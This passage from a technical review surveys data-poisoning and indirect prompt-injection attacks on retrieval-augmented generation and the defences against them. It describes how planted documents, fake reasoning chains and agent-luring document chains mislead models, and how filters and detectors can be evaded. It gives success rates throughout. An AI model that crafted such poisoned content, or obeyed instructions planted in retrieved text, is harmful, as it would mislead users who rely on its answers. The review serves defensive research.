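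The wording of the question also affected accuracy when the model was given no documents. GPT-4.1 answered 88.9% of the neutral questions about ordinary treatments correctly, but only 66.7% when the wording presupposed the wrong answer. The study's main limits are its small number of questions and its use of a language model to classify the answers. Amirshahi and colleagues also chose most of the documents themselves, so the results show how false evidence affects the model's answers but not how often retrieval would supply it.

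### Irrelevant passages and the order of passages

Accurate evidence can also do harm if it is irrelevant. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines a distractor as a retrieved text that resembles the question but is irrelevant to it, such as a report on a different transformer at Northgate. *MUDDLE* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2024, which found that irrelevant text lowers the quality of answers and that the harm depends on how the text relates to the question, with some completely off-topic documents even improving the answers.

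Later results suggest that passages related to the question but unable to answer it are more dangerous than obviously irrelevant ones. Fasolino's model declined to answer when the passages were plainly off topic. But *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* cites a 2025 finding that strong models often invent an answer when the context is related but insufficient. It also cites a 2024 finding that replacing the right passage with an irrelevant one sometimes made models more willing to decline. A report on the wrong Northgate transformer could therefore be worse for an analyst than a report on an unrelated subject.

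Passage order was once a prominent concern because models make less use of a relevant passage placed between many others, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Amirshahi and colleagues tested order on GPT-4.1 by pairing a helpful document with a misleading one. In two published comparisons, accuracy was 6 and 8 points higher when the helpful document came second, but the confidence intervals overlapped. With only two documents there is no middle, so this result doesn't show that the effect has disappeared in long prompts.

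Order within a planted document had a clearer effect. When Zhurekbay and colleagues moved the denial to the end of their passage, the attack's success rate fell by 12 points. They suggest that an early denial leaves the model less chance to recover the correct answer.

### Documents that imitate reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This might help them notice that a passage is false, but an attacker can also imitate these steps. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdversarialCoT*, planted one document per question, written like the target model's own reasoning. Each document raises a question, discusses several pieces of evidence and concludes with the attacker's answer. A second model then read the target's response, found the evidence that had led the target to reject the document, and rewrote the document to rebut that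 evidence. It did this up to three times.

The first drafts succeeded 21% to 47% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5, and the revised drafts succeeded 52% to 80% of the time. Some of the gain came from better retrieval, but the documents were also more likely to mislead the model once retrieved. On MS MARCO, the share of retrieved documents that misled DeepSeek-R1 rose from 48% to 74%.

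Song and colleagues also compared a standard 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reasoning model of the same size. The table gives the success rate for questions where the retriever returned the planted document.

| Planted document | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore the context and give a certain answer | 68.4% | 33.7% |
| False statement of fact (PoisonedRAG) | 58.6% | 51.5% |
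| Imitated reasoning, first draft | 71.6% | 75.7% |
| Imitated reasoning, revised | 79.1% | 81.3% |

Reasoning halved the effect of a crude command and slightly reduced that of a false statement, but it gave no protection against a document that already contained the reasoning. The researchers checked every answer by hand, which makes these rates more reliable than rates from string matching. But the attack requires unusual access, because the attacker must see which documents the system retrieved and what the model wrote while reasoning. Documents revised against one model also usually worked less well on another.

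### Why a model can obey instructions in a passage

A retrieved passage can contain commands as well as claims. Planting such commands is called indirect prompt injection, and it works because the generator receives the operator's instructions, the passages and the question as a single sequence of tokens. The attention formula has no term for who wrote a token or whether that person may give orders. Developers mark the parts of the prompt and train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, but the model learns only a tendency to do so, and a command in a passage can still override them. By contrast, a well-designed database program passes a user's text separately from its commands, so the database never executes the text.

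The model cannot ignore every sentence that looks like an instruction, because inspection reports are full of them ("replace the seal before returning the unit to service") and the analyst may well ask what they are. The model has to report such sentences without acting on them, and the difference between reporting and acting depends on context. Fasolino cites a 2023 study showing that any channel that delivers text to a model can carry hidden instructions, so the risk extends beyond the document collection to web pages and the output of other software.

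Screening for commands does not solve the problem of false evidence. Zhang and colleagues tried using a language model to detect planted instructions. This reduced the success rate of a direct command to 6%, but the two versions of CorruptRAG still succeeded 94% and 92% of the time. The CorruptRAG text contains a false claim about which sources are out of date, but no instructions.

### Whether stronger models resist better

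These weaknesses may be limited to older or smaller models. Korn notes that earlier work found stronger models more resistant to poisoning, and systems built on Claude markedly so. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested this broadly, planting one document per question and using only questions that the system answered correctly without it. The figures below are averages of their published success rates across three datasets.

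| Model | Plain false statement | Outdated-source claim (CorruptRAG) | Named denial (DenialRAG) | Direct command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 77% | 90% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 72% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 80% | 85% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 46% | 52% | 45% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | 77% | 74% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 84% | 69% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 79% | 40% | 55% |
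| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43% | 52% | 52% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 resisted plain false statements and named denials much better than the two small open models did, but newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-4o, the oldest of the large models, did better than GPT-5.2 against all four attacks. GPT-5.5 was still vulnerable to claims that other sources were outdated. This attack succeeded twice as often against it as DenialRAG did, so an operator who tested only with DenialRAG would miss it.

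The exact rates deserve some caution, partly because Zhurekbay and colleagues scored answers by string match, which can overstate an attack's success. The rates also vary between studies. The same version of CorruptRAG succeeded against GPT-4o 85% to 89% of the time in the original study, but only 36% to 57% of the time in Zhurekbay and colleagues' study, possibly because the later study left out questions that the system could not answer correctly to begin with.

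*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports attack success rates of 47% for GPT-5.3, 53% for GPT-4o, 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93% for Llama 4. The test used only 15 scenarios, so GPT-5.3 and Claude differ by just two. Claude had far fewer safety violations than GPT-5.3 (7% against 33%), apparently because it acknowledged the planted content without passing on harmful instructions. How robust a model looks can therefore depend on whether the test measures repeated falsehoods or dangerous advice.

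A more capable model can be easier to mislead. In tests of InceptionRAG, an attack that splits a false conclusion between two documents, Zhang and colleagues misled Gemini 2.0 Flash on 88% of questions from one dataset but the much smaller Llama 2 7B on only 46%. The smaller model was probably harder to mislead because it often failed to connect the two documents. Both models are old, but this explanation should apply to newer ones too. A model that cannot make such connections would also miss the genuine link between Northgate's transformer and its faulty seal.

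## Pipelines that search or read more than once

The attacks described so far mostly targeted pipelines that search once and read all the passages in one call. If a forged report determines the answer in that call, nothing prompts the system to search for more evidence. Three other designs search or read more than once, which gives the system more chances to detect a source that disagrees with the rest.

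### An agent that chooses its own searches

In agentic retrieval, a model decides what to search for and when to stop. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) writes one round of the process as:

(rₜ, qₜ) = π(Q, hₜ₋₁)

The agent π uses the user's question Q and the history hₜ₋₁ of earlier reasoning, searches and passages to produce a reasoning step rₜ and a new search query qₜ. The retriever returns passages for that query, a program adds them to the history, and the agent either searches again or answers.

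Suppose a forged report blames the Northgate failure on lightning. The agent could search for "Northgate lightning March 2025", find no other report of a strike, and discount the claim. But the forged report stays in the history, where it can influence later searches, the decision to stop and the final answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic systems, points out that every extra search is another chance to retrieve planted text.

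### A debate among models that each hold one document

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, introduced a debating pipeline called MADAM-RAG:

1. Each retrieved document goes to a separate copy of the model, which answers the question from that document alone.
2. Another model, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
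3. Each copy reads the aggregator's text and either keeps or revises its own answer.
4. The debate ends when no copy changes its answer, or after three rounds.

The design is partly meant for ambiguous questions. "When was Michael Jordan born?" has two correct answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor of the same name. If only one document mentions the professor, reading each document separately keeps the others from outweighing it.

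On 1,000 questions with inconsistent documents, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B was 27.3% with all the documents in one prompt and 43.1% with debate. Accuracy still fell as Wang and colleagues added more false documents. They made these by swapping names in genuine text, so the test did not include documents written to persuade. Protecting minority views could also help an attacker by protecting a single forged report.

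### A model that reads by writing code

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) keeps the text outside the context window. A program stores it as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes code to search the text or split it into pieces. That code can call a model on each piece, in a loop if necessary, and store the replies in other variables. Only a shortened version of the code's printed output enters the main model's context window. The process ends when the code stores a final answer.

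For the regulator, the code could select every passage that mentions a K-40 transformer, ask a model for the cause of failure in each, and count the causes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design on questions about sets of 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million tokens per set). With GPT-5, the design answered 91.3% correctly, compared with 51.0% for an agent with keyword search. A version that could run code but not call other models scored 88.0%, so most of the gain came from keeping the text outside the context window. Calling other models helped more on a task that required comparing pairs of entries, raising the F1 score from 43.9% to 58.0%.

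### One planted document against four designs

Korn compared these three designs with a single-pass pipeline, using GPT-5-mini in all four. The 921 questions came from Natural Questions, and the retriever's top ten passages for each question included one with the correct answer. The results therefore show how each design handles contradictory evidence, not how often its search fails.

For each question, Korn chose one wrong answer and presented it in two passages, a plain false one and a CorruptRAG one, which dismisses the correct answer as outdated. Each run included only one of the two passages.

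The single-pass and debating pipelines read ten passages, and the agent received ten per search. For the recursive system, Korn retrieved 100 passages, identified the Wikipedia articles they came from and supplied every passage of those articles, typically about 2,600 in all.

| Design | Correct with no attack | Plain false passage succeeded | CorruptRAG succeeded (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
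| Single pass | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% (79.3–84.5%) |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% (40.5–47.2%) |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% (41.3–49.7%) |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% (21.6–27.3%) |

The attack success rates cover only questions that the design answered correctly without the planted passage and for which the passage, once planted, reached it. Changing the design lowered CorruptRAG's success rate by up to 57.5 percentage points without any dedicated defence. The agent and the recursive system resisted plain falsehoods about equally well. The recursive system did better only when the planted passage discredited other sources.

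CorruptRAG succeeded against all four designs on 119 questions, whose correct answers had a median length of 15 characters. It failed against all four on 114 questions, where the median was 56 characters. Korn suggests that a name or date is easier to replace with a plausible substitute than a longer explanation is.

### Wrong answers and hedged answers

Korn counts an attack as successful even if the output lists both answers without choosing between them. Korn also sorted all 921 outputs by type, and under the CorruptRAG attack the results look rather different:

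| Design | Correct | Several answers, no commitment | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 16.5% | 10.9% | 72.6% | 0.1% |
| Agent | 51.5% | 18.2% | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| Debate | 26.8% | 52.2% | 1.5% | 19.4% |
| Recursive | 69.1% | 1.5% | 29.2% | 0.2% |

The agent and the recursive system gave wrong answers equally often. The recursive system had a lower attack success rate mainly because it answered correctly where the agent hedged. That is an advantage, but if an analyst checks the sources whenever an answer is hedged, the two systems would mislead them about equally often.

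The debating pipeline almost never gave only the false answer, and nearly all the attacks counted as successful against it produced outputs that listed both the correct and the false answer. In one example, seven copies of the model supported the correct origin of the name Marilyn and one supported the planted origin, but the aggregator presented both as correct.

Even with no planted document, the debate failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions, so this caution was not a response to the attack. Korn's version may also be weaker than the original because its copies read one another's raw replies instead of the aggregator's summary. This design follows the published code but not the published description.

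*PURPOSE* (2026) later tested several attacks on MADAM-RAG. None lowered its accuracy by more than 6 points on average, and the strongest mainly made it hedge more. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) studied the shared memory that debating models consult. When the memory passed on a ranked set of conflicting facts instead of a single winner, successful attacks fell from 22 to 7 out of 122 poisoned items. Showing models the disagreement can therefore help, but Korn's aggregator was given the disagreement and still could not settle it.

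Korn's data provide little evidence that debate detects attacks. The judge model labelled 21.6% of the debate's answers as correct and as pointing out the contradiction, the highest rate of the four designs. But when people checked a sample across all four designs, only 48.5% of these labels were right. The judge also gave this label to 17% of the debate's answers when there was no planted document. In most of these errors, the judge confused two kinds of correct answer, so they should have little effect on the attack success rates.

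### Being retrieved and being persuasive

CorruptRAG could beat the plain passage because the retriever returns it more often or because its wording is more persuasive. To separate the two, Korn first looked only at questions for which both passages reached the system in their respective runs:

Wording effect = C(both) − P(both)

Retrieval effect = (C − P) − wording effect

C and P are the success rates of CorruptRAG and the plain passage over all 921 questions, and "both" marks the same rates over the shared set only. The results are in percentage points.

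| Design | Total gap | Wording effect | Retrieval effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 50.2 | 32.2 | 18.0 |
| Agent | 34.5 | 30.2 | 4.3 |
| Debate | 17.7 | −1.8 | 19.5 |
| Recursive | 8.4 | 8.2 | 0.2 |

CorruptRAG reached every design almost every time. The plain passage reached the recursive system 94.5% of the time, so better retrieval could add almost nothing there, and it reached the others about 61.5% of the time. The retrieval effect is also small for the agent because it usually rejected the plain passage even when that passage was retrieved.

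Korn concludes that wording accounts for most of CorruptRAG's advantage in every design except debate. For the single-pass pipeline, this conclusion depends on whether retrieval or wording is counted first. Korn's method in effect starts by having the plain passage always retrieved, which adds 18 points, and then improves its wording, which adds 32. If the wording is improved first, while the passage still reaches the generator only 61.5% of the time, wording adds about 20 points (0.615 × 32.2) and retrieval adds the other 30. For the agent, wording adds more than retrieval in either order, though only about 19 points to 16 when wording is counted first.

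The wording effect was large in the two designs that read passages together and small in the two that can read them separately. This makes sense if CorruptRAG works by discrediting the passages around it, which it can't do when a model reads the planted passage alone. This explanation is clearest for debate. For the recursive system, whether it holds depends on how the code divides the text, which Korn did not analyse.

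Korn searched the wrong answers for typical CorruptRAG phrases such as "latest data" and found at least one in 34% of the single-pass pipeline's wrong answers and 63% of the agent's, but in none of the debate's. The debate gave only 14 wrong answers, so that result could be chance. Korn suggests that repeated searching exposes the agent to more of the attacker's language, but the agent also describes its searches in its answers, which gives it more chances to repeat what it read.

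### Whether dilution explains the recursive result

The decomposition compares two attacks on the same design, so it cannot show why the recursive system was the most robust overall. That system may compare sources better, or one planted document may have less influence among 2,600 passages than among ten. Korn's experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

There is good evidence that planted text has more influence when it makes up a larger share of the material the system uses. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, the system cited planted text in almost every answer whether the attacker had inserted one passage or five. With five, the planted share of the references rose from about 22% to 42%, and the attack succeeded more often. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) also reports that retrieving more passages can reduce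 the influence of any one planted passage.

But dilution alone doesn't explain Korn's results well. In the original tests of CorruptRAG, extra correct passages weakened a plain false passage far more than they weakened CorruptRAG. If only dilution were at work, the recursive system should have reduced the plain passage's success rate much more than CorruptRAG's. Instead, it cut each by roughly two thirds compared with the single-pass pipeline. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and numbers of passages.

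The dilution is also smaller than the figure of 2,600 implies. Most passages in a long article are irrelevant to the question, and code that searches for a name may leave only a few for the model to read.

A direct test would be to give the same passages to a model that reads them in one call. About 90% of the recursive system's inputs were too long for GPT-5-mini's context window, so this test would need a different model. Korn proposes this test and another that gives the simpler pipelines 50 or 100 passages, but ran neither.

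### Time and cost

| Design | Median time per question | Estimated cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 6.4 seconds | $0.40 |
| Agent | 11.0 seconds | $1.10 |
| Debate | 336.9 seconds | $22.90 |
| Recursive | 79.5 seconds | $63.00 |

The agent offers the best tradeoff in Korn's test, because it nearly halves CorruptRAG's success rate and adds less than five seconds. The debate was slow largely because its copies ran one after another, so running them in parallel would make it faster. The costs are estimates because Korn did not record tokens per question.

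Recursive systems can also become much slower when the models they call can make recursive calls too. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the design, allowing this second level raised the time per question from 89.3 to 344.5 seconds. The second level doesn't reliably improve answers either. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5's score on the pair-comparison task from 58.0% to 65.5%, but on another long-text task lowered the score of Qwen3-Coder, which made more coding errors, from 48.0% to 26.0%.

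### Attacks adapted to agents

Korn's attacker did not know which design would read the planted document. In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who expects an agent and plants a chain of documents for it. The first documents match the agent's likely searches and suggest a new search, later ones keep the agent on that path, and the last supplies the attacker's answer.

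Across four models and three datasets, the chain succeeded 23% to 78% of the time, while PoisonedRAG never exceeded 10%. Merging the chain into one document reduced its success on HotpotQA from 39% to 12% with one model and from 51% to 6% with another. The attack therefore exploits the agent's ability to follow up on what it reads, which also helps the agent check suspicious claims. Choi and colleagues let the attacker watch the agent's searches in the main test. When they removed that access for two of the models, the chain still succeeded 23% to 38% of the time.

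The low rates for PoisonedRAG do not show that agents resist ordinary falsehoods. The attacker's answer in this test was a fixed harmful statement unrelated to the question, which an agent can easily dismiss as irrelevant. The models were also fairly old.

*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested search agents built on five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, with deceptive documents written for each question. AuthChain, an existing attack that plants one document per question, led the agents to treat false evidence as valid on 28% to 70% of questions. Korn's 43.8% falls within that range, although the two studies define success differently.

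Wang and colleagues also built an attack in which a model compares successful and failed attempts, then rewrites its strategies for the next round. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 88% of questions correctly with no attack, 37% under AuthChain and 11% after the first round of the new attack. It accepted false evidence less often under the new attack than under AuthChain (24% against 55%). But in 65% of cases under the new attack, it detected a contradiction, could not resolve it and declined to answer, compared with 8% under AuthChain.

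These figures come from 100 questions per dataset, and the attack inserted its documents directly into the search results, so they did not have to outrank other documents in a real index. Wang and colleagues did not test products for long research tasks, in which an agent may run many more searches before it answers.

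## Defences that filter or vote on the evidence

The four pipeline designs that Korn compared were not designed to resist poisoning. Dedicated defences mostly act between retrieval and the final answer, and they depend on different assumptions about a planted passage. One family of filters relies on the planted passage looking different from the genuine passages around it. A second relies on a successful attack leaving a trace in the generator's internal signals. The third has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, without trying to identify the planted passage. This relies on most passages being sound.

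### Filters that compare passages with one another

*GRADA* (2025) is a reranker that links each retrieved passage to the ones it resembles. Each link works like a vote, and passages with many strong links move up the ranking. In its tests, the planted passages had an average similarity of only 0.35 to the genuine ones, so they moved down. A planted passage has to match the question to be retrieved, but the older attacks don't try to make it resemble the other passages too. A copy of a genuine report with one name changed would presumably keep most of the original's links.

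*TrustRAG* (2025) has two stages. The first uses the K-means algorithm to cluster passages with similar embeddings and removes suspicious ones. In the second, called conflict resolution, the generator compares the remaining passages with its own knowledge. On Natural Questions with a poisoning rate of 20%, the attack succeeded 50% of the time with clustering alone and 18% of the time with conflict resolution alone. At higher poisoning rates, clustering alone worked better, with the attack succeeding 2% to 19% of the time, compared with 28% to 41% for conflict resolution alone.

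A likely explanation is that clustering detects planted texts by their resemblance to each other, which a lone text does not have. If so, resemblance to other passages counts against a passage in TrustRAG's first stage but in its favour in GRADA, so GRADA could let through several near-identical forgeries. When there is only one forgery, TrustRAG depends on conflict resolution. Dahal and Xiong tested this case, and whether TrustRAG helped at all depended on how they scored the answers. Conflict resolution also relies on parametric memory, which cannot help with Northgate's service history.

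### Detectors that read attention or activations

If one passage out of ten overrides the other nine, the generator must be relying on it unusually heavily. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, look for this in the attention weights. For each passage they add up the attention that the answer's tokens pay to it, then convert the totals into percentages:

share of passage t = 100 × score(t) / Σ score(i), summed over all retrieved passages i

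Their filter calculates the variance of these shares. If the variance is above a threshold, it removes the passage with the largest share and repeats the calculation, up to a set number of removals. The threshold, 26.2, is one standard deviation above the average variance for a set of clean questions.

If a planted passage receives 37% of the attention and nine genuine ones receive 7% each, the average share is 10% and the variance is (27² + 9 × 3²) / 10 = 81, so the filter removes the planted passage. If the shares are 19% and 9%, the variance is (9² + 9 × 1²) / 10 = 9, and the planted passage stays even though it receives about twice the attention of each genuine one. With ten passages, the threshold corresponds to a share of about 25%, three times that of each other passage.

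The filter worked well against attacks written without it in mind. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, it lowered the success rate of a planted command against Llama 2 from 88.2% to 5.0%, and that of PoisonedRAG against GPT-4o from 26.6% to 9.2%. (OpenAI does not expose GPT-4o's attention weights, so the filter used those of a small open model.) It was less effective with a small DeepSeek reasoning model, where it lowered the success rate of a planted command on Natural Questions from 33.0% to 19.3%. With no attack, accuracy fell by 4% to 6% on average. In these tests, one passage in ten was planted and the filter could remove at most one, but an operator would not know in advance how many removals to allow.

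Choudhary and colleagues also attacked their own filter. They optimised planted passages to produce the false answer while keeping attention evenly spread, and succeeded up to 35% of the time. The attack needed access to the model's internals and the exact genuine passages, and took up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) per question. They tested only 20 questions per dataset, so each success moves the rate by five percentage points.

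*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) detects poisoned answers from the model's activations, the values that its layers compute as it reads. It records these at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. A small neural network compares them with labelled examples of correct and poisoned answers and assigns the label of the nearest example. Across three datasets and five models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the method detected 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones.

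With those rates, most alarms would probably be false in daily use, where poisoned answers are presumably rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 answers are poisoned, and that the detector catches 98% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 98 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. The detector was also trained only on correct answers and the attacker's answers, so it is uncertain how it would respond to ordinary mistakes. Tran and colleagues class RevPRAG as a detection mechanism, meaning that it flags suspicious output without necessarily removing anything, so the analyst would learn that an answer was suspect but would not get a better one.

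### A guarantee from voting

Voting can give a guarantee that does not depend on what a forgery looks like. Suppose the retriever returns nine passages about the Northgate failure, and the model answers from each one separately. Seven answers blame moisture and two blame lightning. An attacker who rewrites one of the moisture passages can switch its vote to lightning, which cuts moisture's lead by two.

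| Passages altered | Worst possible vote, moisture to lightning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 2 |
| 1 | 6 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 to 4 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 |

In general, with a lead of L votes and m altered passages, the answer is safe as long as

L > 2m

The original lead here is 5 votes, so the answer survives two altered passages but not three. This holds however persuasive the altered text is, because the model reads each passage separately and a passage can affect only its own vote. There is no such limit when the model reads the passages together.

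Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a defence called RobustRAG on this principle in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. They mainly consider an attacker who inserts passages instead of rewriting existing ones. Inserting m passages pushes the m lowest-ranked genuine ones out of the top k. The leading answer is safe if it is more than m votes ahead among the genuine votes that remain.

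The effect of inserting passages depends on which existing passages drop out. If two insertions push out two "moisture" passages, the remaining vote is 5 to 2, and the lead of 3 withstands two planted votes. If three insertions push out both "lightning" passages and one "moisture" passage, the remaining vote is 6 to 0, and the answer is safe against all three planted votes. The rule for rewritten passages could not guarantee safety against three.

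Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers rarely match word for word. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords:

1. The model answers from each passage separately, or says "I don't know".
2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer.
3. The program discards keywords whose count is below a threshold.
4. The model writes the final answer from the surviving keywords, without seeing the passages.

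Suppose the threshold is four, an attacker inserts two passages, and the remaining genuine answers mention "moisture" five times, "lightning" twice and "sabotage" never. The attacker can add at most two to any count and cannot lower any of them. "Moisture" is therefore always kept and "sabotage" never is, but the attacker can decide whether "lightning" is, so there are two possible keyword lists. If the model answers correctly from both, no pair of inserted passages can make its answer wrong. Each additional borderline keyword doubles the number of lists, and the procedure gives no guarantee when there are more than 15 such keywords. A second version of RobustRAG adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate readings, which suits longer answers better.

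On RealtimeQA, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly with no attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary pipeline. In the main tests, which allowed one malicious passage among ten, its certified accuracy was 38%, meaning that for that share of questions, no malicious passage could have made the answer wrong. The other answers might also survive an attack, but this is not guaranteed. In tests, the success rate of actual attacks fell from over 90% to about 10%.

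The certificate covers even attackers who know everything about the defence, a guarantee that testing particular attacks cannot provide. But calculating it requires passages known to be genuine and the correct answer. It therefore measures how well the method does on test questions and cannot certify a live briefing.

### What separate reading costs

Voting on answers drawn from separate passages can miss a conclusion that depends on more than one passage. The earlier Northgate inference needs both passage A (the seal defect) and passage B (the transformer's model and year). A model asked whether a known defect could explain the failure cannot tell from either passage alone, so it should answer "I don't know" both times, leaving the correct answer with no votes. If a forged passage attributes the failure to lightning, that answer may receive the only vote. RobustRAG lowers its keyword threshold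 when few passages yield an answer, so the forgery could then determine the result by itself.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, measured how RobustRAG affects accuracy when there is no attack, using 100 questions per dataset.

| Generator | Natural Questions, without → with RobustRAG | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 71% → 64% | 82% → 87% | 73% → 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% → 67% | 86% → 79% | 76% → 55% |
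| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69% → 63% | 77% → 76% | 71% → 55% |

For every model, the loss was larger on HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts, than on the other two datasets. It ranged from 16 to 21 points there, while TrustRAG, which lets the generator read passages together, lost only 2 to 5.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a less consistent loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, RobustRAG lowered the accuracy of Vicuna 7B from 55% to 44% but raised that of Mistral 7B from 55% to 57%. Mistral's accuracy without the defence was 18 points lower than in the other study, so the ordinary pipeline may already have been failing many of the questions that require connecting documents.

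RobustRAG can also read passages in small groups. If it divides ten passages into five pairs, the model can combine passages A and B when they are in the same pair. Random pairing would put them together one time in nine, but RobustRAG pairs neighbours in the ranking, which may raise or lower that chance. Larger groups are more likely to contain both passages but leave fewer votes, so with two groups of five, one forged passage can corrupt half the vote.

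### Guarantees that keep passages together

PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel both try to find the majority view before the generator reads anything, so that the generator needs only one call.

PRA-RAG compares combinations of passages, such as the 56 possible combinations of three from a set of eight. It represents each combination by its passages' embeddings and looks for the combination at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of all the combinations. It then gives the generator a weighted average of that combination's three embeddings. In tests by Tan and colleagues, PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with about 26 or 27 for RobustRAG.

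The method needs a majority of clean combinations, which is harder to get than a majority of clean passages. For K passages, combinations of n and ε planted texts, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from K. One planted text among eight leaves 35 clean combinations out of 56, which is enough. Two leave only 20. With twelve passages, the method tolerates two planted texts (120 clean combinations out of 220) but not three (84).

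The guarantee limits the angle by which planted texts can move the result in embedding space. Under attack, the average certified limits ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. Limits above 90 degrees would permit a complete change of meaning, and none of the limits, large or small, guarantees a correct answer.

PRA-RAG's low measured attack success rates are more impressive than its certificate. With Mistral 7B on HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG succeeded 3% of the time against PRA-RAG and 24% against RobustRAG. But PRA-RAG answered only 37% of the questions correctly under attack, compared with 56% for RobustRAG. PRA-RAG's accuracy without an attack is unclear, because the published results give 38% in one place and 49% in another for what appears to be the same setup.

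RAGSentinel instead measures how each passage changes the internal state of a separate, smaller model. It runs that model on the question alone and on the question with each passage, then subtracts the first result from each of the others. After removing what all the passages have in common, it finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the results. Outliers affect a median less than an average. For example, the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 22, but the median is 3. RAGSentinel discards passages far from the geometric median and keeps at most half of those retrieved.

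Quan and colleagues prove that the selected passages will all be genuine if the planted passages are a minority, the genuine ones agree closely enough, and the planted ones lie far enough away. An operator cannot check the last two conditions without already knowing which passages are planted. The conditions also become harder to meet as the number of planted passages grows, because the bound on the error in locating the centre contains the factor k / (k − 2m), where m of the k passages are planted. With ten passages, this factor is 1.25 if one is planted and 5 if four are.

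When one of the ten passages was planted, the attack succeeded 3% to 11% of the time, and with two it succeeded less than 14% of the time. With four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. On clean questions, Llama 3.1 8B lost 7 points of accuracy on Natural Questions, 14 on MS MARCO and 15 on HotpotQA. Discarding at least half of the evidence is a plausible cause of these losses, especially on questions that need two particular passages. The paper describes the loss on clean questions as negligible, which is true of only some combinations of model and dataset.

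Attackers who knew RAGSentinel's method did only slightly better, raising the success rate on HotpotQA from 8% to as much as 11%. But they could not query the smaller model, and Quan and colleagues leave stronger attacks that do query it as an open problem. The default smaller model is public, so an attacker could guess which one it is and practise on a copy.

### When the majority is wrong

All these majority methods fail once planted passages outnumber useful genuine ones. This was the case in PoisonedRAG's original test, which had five planted texts for five retrieval places. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person could not find the right answer from the passages alone under those conditions. Planted passages can also win when most of the retrieved reports are genuine, because if only one of those reports addresses the question, two forgeries can outvote it.

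A majority can also be wrong without an attacker. Suppose nine old documents describe Northgate's original seal and one records that engineers replaced it in 2019. A vote on the seal's condition would go 9 to 1 against the only current source. GRADA might rank the maintenance record lower because it resembles the others less. The attention filter might remove it because a passage that settles the question tends to attract attention. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this risk and assume that at least two genuine passages support the correct answer.

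CorruptRAG makes the problem worse because its planted text also includes a claim that the other sources are out of date. Voting cannot distinguish the planted text from the genuine maintenance record, so an analyst would have to check where each document came from.

Counting passages also overstates the evidence when they share a source. If one inspector misdiagnosed a fault and eight later reports copied the diagnosis, the mistake gets nine votes. The mathematical guarantee still holds, but it only means that changing a few more passages won't change the majority answer.

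### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

Developers test their defences with different attacks, models and questions, which makes the results hard to compare. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks against seven defences under the same conditions, with GPT-4o mini as the generator and five retrieved passages. The table shows accuracy and attack success rate for three of the attacks on 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

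| Defence | PoisonedRAG (accuracy / success) | CorruptRAG | Planted command |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% / 62% | 4% / 88% | 2% / 94% |
| Rewording the question | 25% / 62% | 4% / 83% | 1% / 93% |
| Filtering improbable text | 27% / 60% | 4% / 89% | 3% / 94% |
| Filtering by embedding length | 27% / 61% | 4% / 89% | 3% / 94% |
| InstructRAG (explains the evidence first) | 39% / 57% | 37% / 62% | 54% / 41% |
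| AstuteRAG (compares evidence with memory) | 39% / 58% | 23% / 69% | 42% / 42% |
| RobustRAG | 43% / 31% | 46% / 26% | 39% / 28% |
| TrustRAG | 68% / 5% | 70% / 4% | 72% / 3% |

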